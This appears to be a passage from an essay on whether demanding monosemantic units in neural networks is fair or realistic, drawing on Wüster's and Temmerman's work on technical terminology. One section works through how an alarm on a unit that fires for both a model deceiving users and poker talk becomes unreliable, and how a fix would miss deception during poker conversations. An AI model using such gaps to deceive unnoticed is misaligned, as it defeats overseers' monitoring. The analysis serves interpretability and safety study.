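Practical differences between networks and brains also matter. Researchers can record and alter a network's neurons as they like. No court could ask a judge to go through this, because neuroscience isn't advanced enough and judges have a right to privacy. Engineers can also redesign a network, which makes them responsible for its faults in a way that nobody is responsible for the wiring of a judge's brain. Even opponents of a double standard agree that transparency is valuable, so it makes sense to ask for more of it where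 it is easier to achieve. The demand can still be too strict, for example if a hospital had to give up an accurate system for a clearer but less accurate one.

Explanations by beliefs may not always be available. Suppose a unit in an image network calculates something like this from the colours of individual pixels:

*x*₁⁷ · *x*₄ · ∛*x*₅ / *x*₂³

Nobody can say what belief this corresponds to, so explaining the network's decision requires describing its design. If the network uses this quantity as one variable with one causal role, the unit could meet the strict definition of monosemanticity and still mean nothing to the person reading it. A condition for trust would therefore have to require that people can understand the units, as well as that each has one meaning.

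Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, argues that stricter rules for AI are not a double standard. Human decisions are opaque, but the hidden processes behind them evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, so people know roughly what to expect. No human official will decide to turn the universe into paper clips, but some researchers fear that an AI system might pursue a badly specified goal to that kind of extreme. AI systems change quickly and differ in their goals and training data. Hill argues that if new kinds of people varied as much, nobody should trust them with important decisions either. The same rule therefore applies to humans and AI, and it is stricter in practice for AI because its hidden processes are less predictable.

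Marti and colleagues found that people are less uniform than this suggests, even for common nouns, and human decisions can be disastrous. But people who disagree about whether seals are graceful still behave in familiar ways around seals, and we know from long experience which human mistakes to guard against. Nobody has comparable experience of what a new network will do with a unit that mixes unrelated things. Hill gives a good reason to examine networks more closely than people, but no reason to think that single-meaning units are the only way to do it.

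### Asking what someone meant

People can also tolerate ambiguity because they have ways to resolve it. Making Science Public's *Polysemy, safety and epistemic risks in AI discourse* gives the example "I missed her", which could mean that the speaker is sad about someone's absence, arrived too late to meet her, or threw something at her and didn't hit her. The conversation usually makes the meaning obvious, and if it doesn't, the listener can ask.

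A network can use context too. The same post describes work by Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom on autoencoder features that are active together. The word "how" can mean "in what way" or "to what degree", and the mixture of active features seems to reflect the model's uncertainty between the two meanings. Allowing only one active feature per word would lose this information. But each feature in the mixture could still have one meaning, so the example is compatible with wanting monosemantic units, though it counts against expecting words to be unambiguous.

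Polysemantic units cause trouble mainly for a person or monitoring program that reads one unit without the rest. Suppose a unit fires whenever a model deceives a user, which happens in one reply out of 10,000, and also whenever the model discusses poker, which happens in one out of 100. An alarm attached to this unit would go off about 101 times in 10,000 replies, and about 100 of those would be for poker. The alarm would be nearly useless, whether or not people have concepts that cover both lying and card games.

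A second unit that fired only for poker could help, because the alarm could stay silent when both units were active. It would then miss a model that deceived someone during a conversation about poker. The fix also works only if someone knows that the first unit has a second meaning. A unit with several meanings may be safe to use if people know them all and its context separates them, but a meaning nobody has noticed can mislead everyone who relies on the unit. Giving units single meanings is therefore only one way to make a monitor reliable.

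### Engineers who wanted one word for each concept

People sometimes set this kind of standard for themselves. The Austrian engineer Eugen Wüster, often called the father of modern terminology, wanted each technical term to stand for one concept and each concept to have one term. Trojar (2017), in *Wüster's View of Terminology*, traces this demand to his practical view of language. Wüster compared words to vehicles that carry thought from one person to another, and held that a good vehicle uses little energy and loses little of its load.

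Wüster demanded sharp concepts, but he didn't think that people already talked this way. He distinguished the norm as it is, which describes how people use words, from the norm as it should be, which experts agree on. Physicists define work as force times distance, but he thought nobody had managed to define the everyday sense of the word. According to Trojar, later readers misread his demand for sharp concepts as a claim that technical concepts are already sharp. Critics of monosemantic units risk a similar mistake if they treat evidence about human concepts as refuting the demand for such units.

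He also called complete success a pious wish, because a technical field has perhaps a thousand times as many concepts as there are word stems. This roughly resembles the shortage of neurons behind superposition. Languages can also combine stems, as networks can combine neurons. Köning (2023), in *Warum ein Terminus immer irgendwie eindeutig sein muss*, doubts that a shortage of stems is the main cause of ambiguous terms, since German can form compounds without limit.

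In practice, Wüster settled for terms that have only one possible meaning in context. He counted four senses of the German word "Äther": the clear sky, a substance once thought to fill space, a class of chemical compounds, and one particular compound in that class. He thought readers could confuse only the two chemical senses, and proposed marking these with extra words or numerals. Köning points out that even schools of terminology that aim to describe usage rather than regulate it still want terms to be unambiguous in context.

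### Introns, biotechnology and clones

In *Questioning the univocity ideal*, Temmerman (1997) tested the demand against the vocabulary of the life sciences and found that it suits some terms better than others. In the 1970s, biologists discovered that many genes are interrupted by stretches of DNA that don't code for proteins. Walter Gilbert suggested in 1978 that these stretches be called introns, while other scientists called them "intervening" or "nonsense" DNA. Francis Crick complained that whether a stretch counted as an intron could depend on how the cell processed it, but he adopted the word because he had no better one. The scientists agreed on what they were naming, so they had little reason to keep several names.

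"Biotechnology", by contrast, can mean manipulating genes to make useful products or, more broadly, can also include baking bread and fermenting wine. Temmerman finds no set of conditions that fits every use and, following Rosch, describes the concept as a prototype. A committee that imposed a sharp definition would have to drop some of the connections that scientists find useful. In *Towards New Ways of Terminology Description*, Temmerman concludes from a wider study of biological publications that only a few categories have clear boundaries.

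Giving a word several meanings can even help a science grow. In 1903 "clone" meant copying plants, for example by cuttings. Biologists extended the word to bacteria, other cells and, in the 1970s, DNA, because all these methods produce identical copies. Using the old word helped them explain the new technique of copying DNA.

The several meanings of "cloning" had helped scientists, but they also caused confusion. By the 1990s, "gene cloning" could mean copying a gene, one step of the procedure, or the whole discipline. When a faster way to copy DNA appeared in the 1980s, some writers called it a kind of cloning and others called it an alternative to cloning. Scientists looked for a clearer word, and Temmerman, who accepts that the ambiguity was real, notes that they often used the more general "amplification" instead.

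The philosopher Beckett Sterner similarly argues, as Making Science Public reports, that ambiguity in scientific language can help or harm a science depending on the context, and that a general ban would overlook this. People who prepare scientific data for computers usually assume that ambiguity only does harm.

### A boundary for a special purpose

In section 69 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein says that the concept of a game has no boundaries, but that people can draw one for a special purpose. The concept is usable without a boundary, except for that purpose. Similarly, people could measure a field in paces long before anyone defined a pace as 75 centimetres.

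One of Wüster's examples shows how this works in engineering. German engineers once reserved the word "steel" for forgeable iron with more than 0.5% carbon or, on another definition, a strength of more than 50 kilograms per square millimetre. Both boundaries were arbitrary, because the metal's capacity to harden changes smoothly as carbon is added. In 1924 a standards committee dropped the distinction and extended "steel" to what people had called wrought iron. An engineer who needed more precision could specify a class such as St 50, steel with a strength of 50 to 60 kilograms per square millimetre.

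If the demand for monosemantic units is a tool of this kind, it isn't unfair. An engineer who asks for St 50 grade steel isn't being unfair to the metal, and the request doesn't depend on whether people have sharp concepts of steel. Fairness matters only when someone makes monosemantic units a condition for using a system, and even then there is a strong case for asking more of networks than of people.

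If the demand is unrealistic, the question becomes whether partial success is worth the effort. Wüster called complete success in standardising terms a pious wish, but he went on standardising them because each clearer term was useful by itself. A single unit that represented only deception would be useful in the same way. The charge that the demand is unrealistic is still serious for anyone who, in Smith's terms, wants a guarantee of safety and not just an example, but they would need evidence about networks to answer it.

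The objection that the demand is undefined holds up best, because a tool needs a specification. Asking for a unit with "one meaning" is like asking for "strong steel" in that the request is incomplete until someone says what the unit is for and how much detail they need. A company that screens a model for help with murder may want separate units for poisoning people and poisoning rats, but a linguist who studies how the model uses the plural doesn't need that distinction. Once they have specified what they want, they can check whether a unit provides it.

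The comparison with terminology fails here because engineers can follow a committee's decision about what counts as steel, but researchers can't make a trained network distinguish two things by writing two labels. If the network doesn't distinguish the two kinds of poisoning, the company needs to know that, and separate labels would hide it.
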